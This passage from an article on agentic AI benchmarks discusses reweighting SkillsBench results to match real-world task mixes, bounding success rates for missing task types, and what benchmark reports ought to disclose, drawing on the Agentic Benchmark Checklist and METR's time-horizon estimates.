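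Adding tasks in the heavily weighted types would help most. If the 84 tasks had followed the shares of public skills, about 45 of them would have been in software and infrastructure. Li and colleagues advise treating the version 1.1 results for cybersecurity and media as descriptive, since those domains have only seven and five tasks.

Reweighting can't correct for task types missing from the benchmark, because there are no results to reweight. Without further assumptions, a researcher can only set limits on the overall success rate. If an agent's reweighted success rate is 60% on the covered types, and those types make up 70% of real use, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. Borrowing a success rate from a similar type narrows the range, but that rate is only a guess for the missing type. The February example borrows rates this way for data analysis and, less visibly,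 for infrastructure.

A missing type of task may be hard to see if the categories are broad. A category called "airline" can have plenty of tasks but none that require an important combination of tools. Keren and colleagues built customer-service tasks from sampled tool sequences, and these cover some of the missing combinations. But a language model judged only whether the sequences were plausible, not how often customers need them, so the new tasks would still need weights from real use.

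### What a benchmark report should disclose

All four methods need information that only the benchmark's builders have. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They ask builders to explain how the outcome they measure relates to the ability they claim to test, describe known flaws and estimate their effect, report statistical uncertainty, and include the score of a trivial agent. A trivial agent's score would expose a problem they found in τ-bench, which counted some empty responses as successes.

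Much of the checklist concerns whether the tasks and graders work. A benchmark could meet those requirements and still have an unusual mix of tasks, so its report also has to state what population the tasks are drawn from. NIST's 2026 guidance makes this hard to avoid, because a claim about generalized accuracy needs a population to generalize to. After changing its own tasks, METR similarly concluded that it needed to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. With the new tasks, its estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to a slightly different distribution of difficulty, although the two sets of models also differed somewhat and the intervals around the estimates overlap. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%.

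SkillsBench shows what useful disclosure looks like, and what would still help:

| What to disclose | What SkillsBench version 1.1 provides | What would make correction easier |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Professional tasks that an agent can do in a terminal | Estimated shares of each type in real use |
| Rejected tasks | The number of submissions and acceptances | Reasons for rejection, and fresh results for a random sample |
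| Filter rules | Contributor checklist and review criteria | The smallest lift and number of runs needed for acceptance |
| Results by task type | Number of tasks and pass rates for eight domains | Uncertainty for each domain |
| Source of guidance | Average quality score, and selection from the top quarter | Who wrote each skill, when, and whether they had seen the task |

Results by task type are the easiest of these to provide, since the builders already have them. But *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skill libraries that change over time, notes that papers in the field often reuse an existing benchmark and report a single success rate.

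With separate results for each kind of task, readers can apply their own weights. Using the figures from version 1.1, an office whose work is 80% documents and 20% software would calculate a lift of 12.4 points, and a laboratory that does 70% natural science and 30% software would calculate 23.6. Both would need skills as good as the benchmark's to get these lifts, so they also need to know where the guidance came from.
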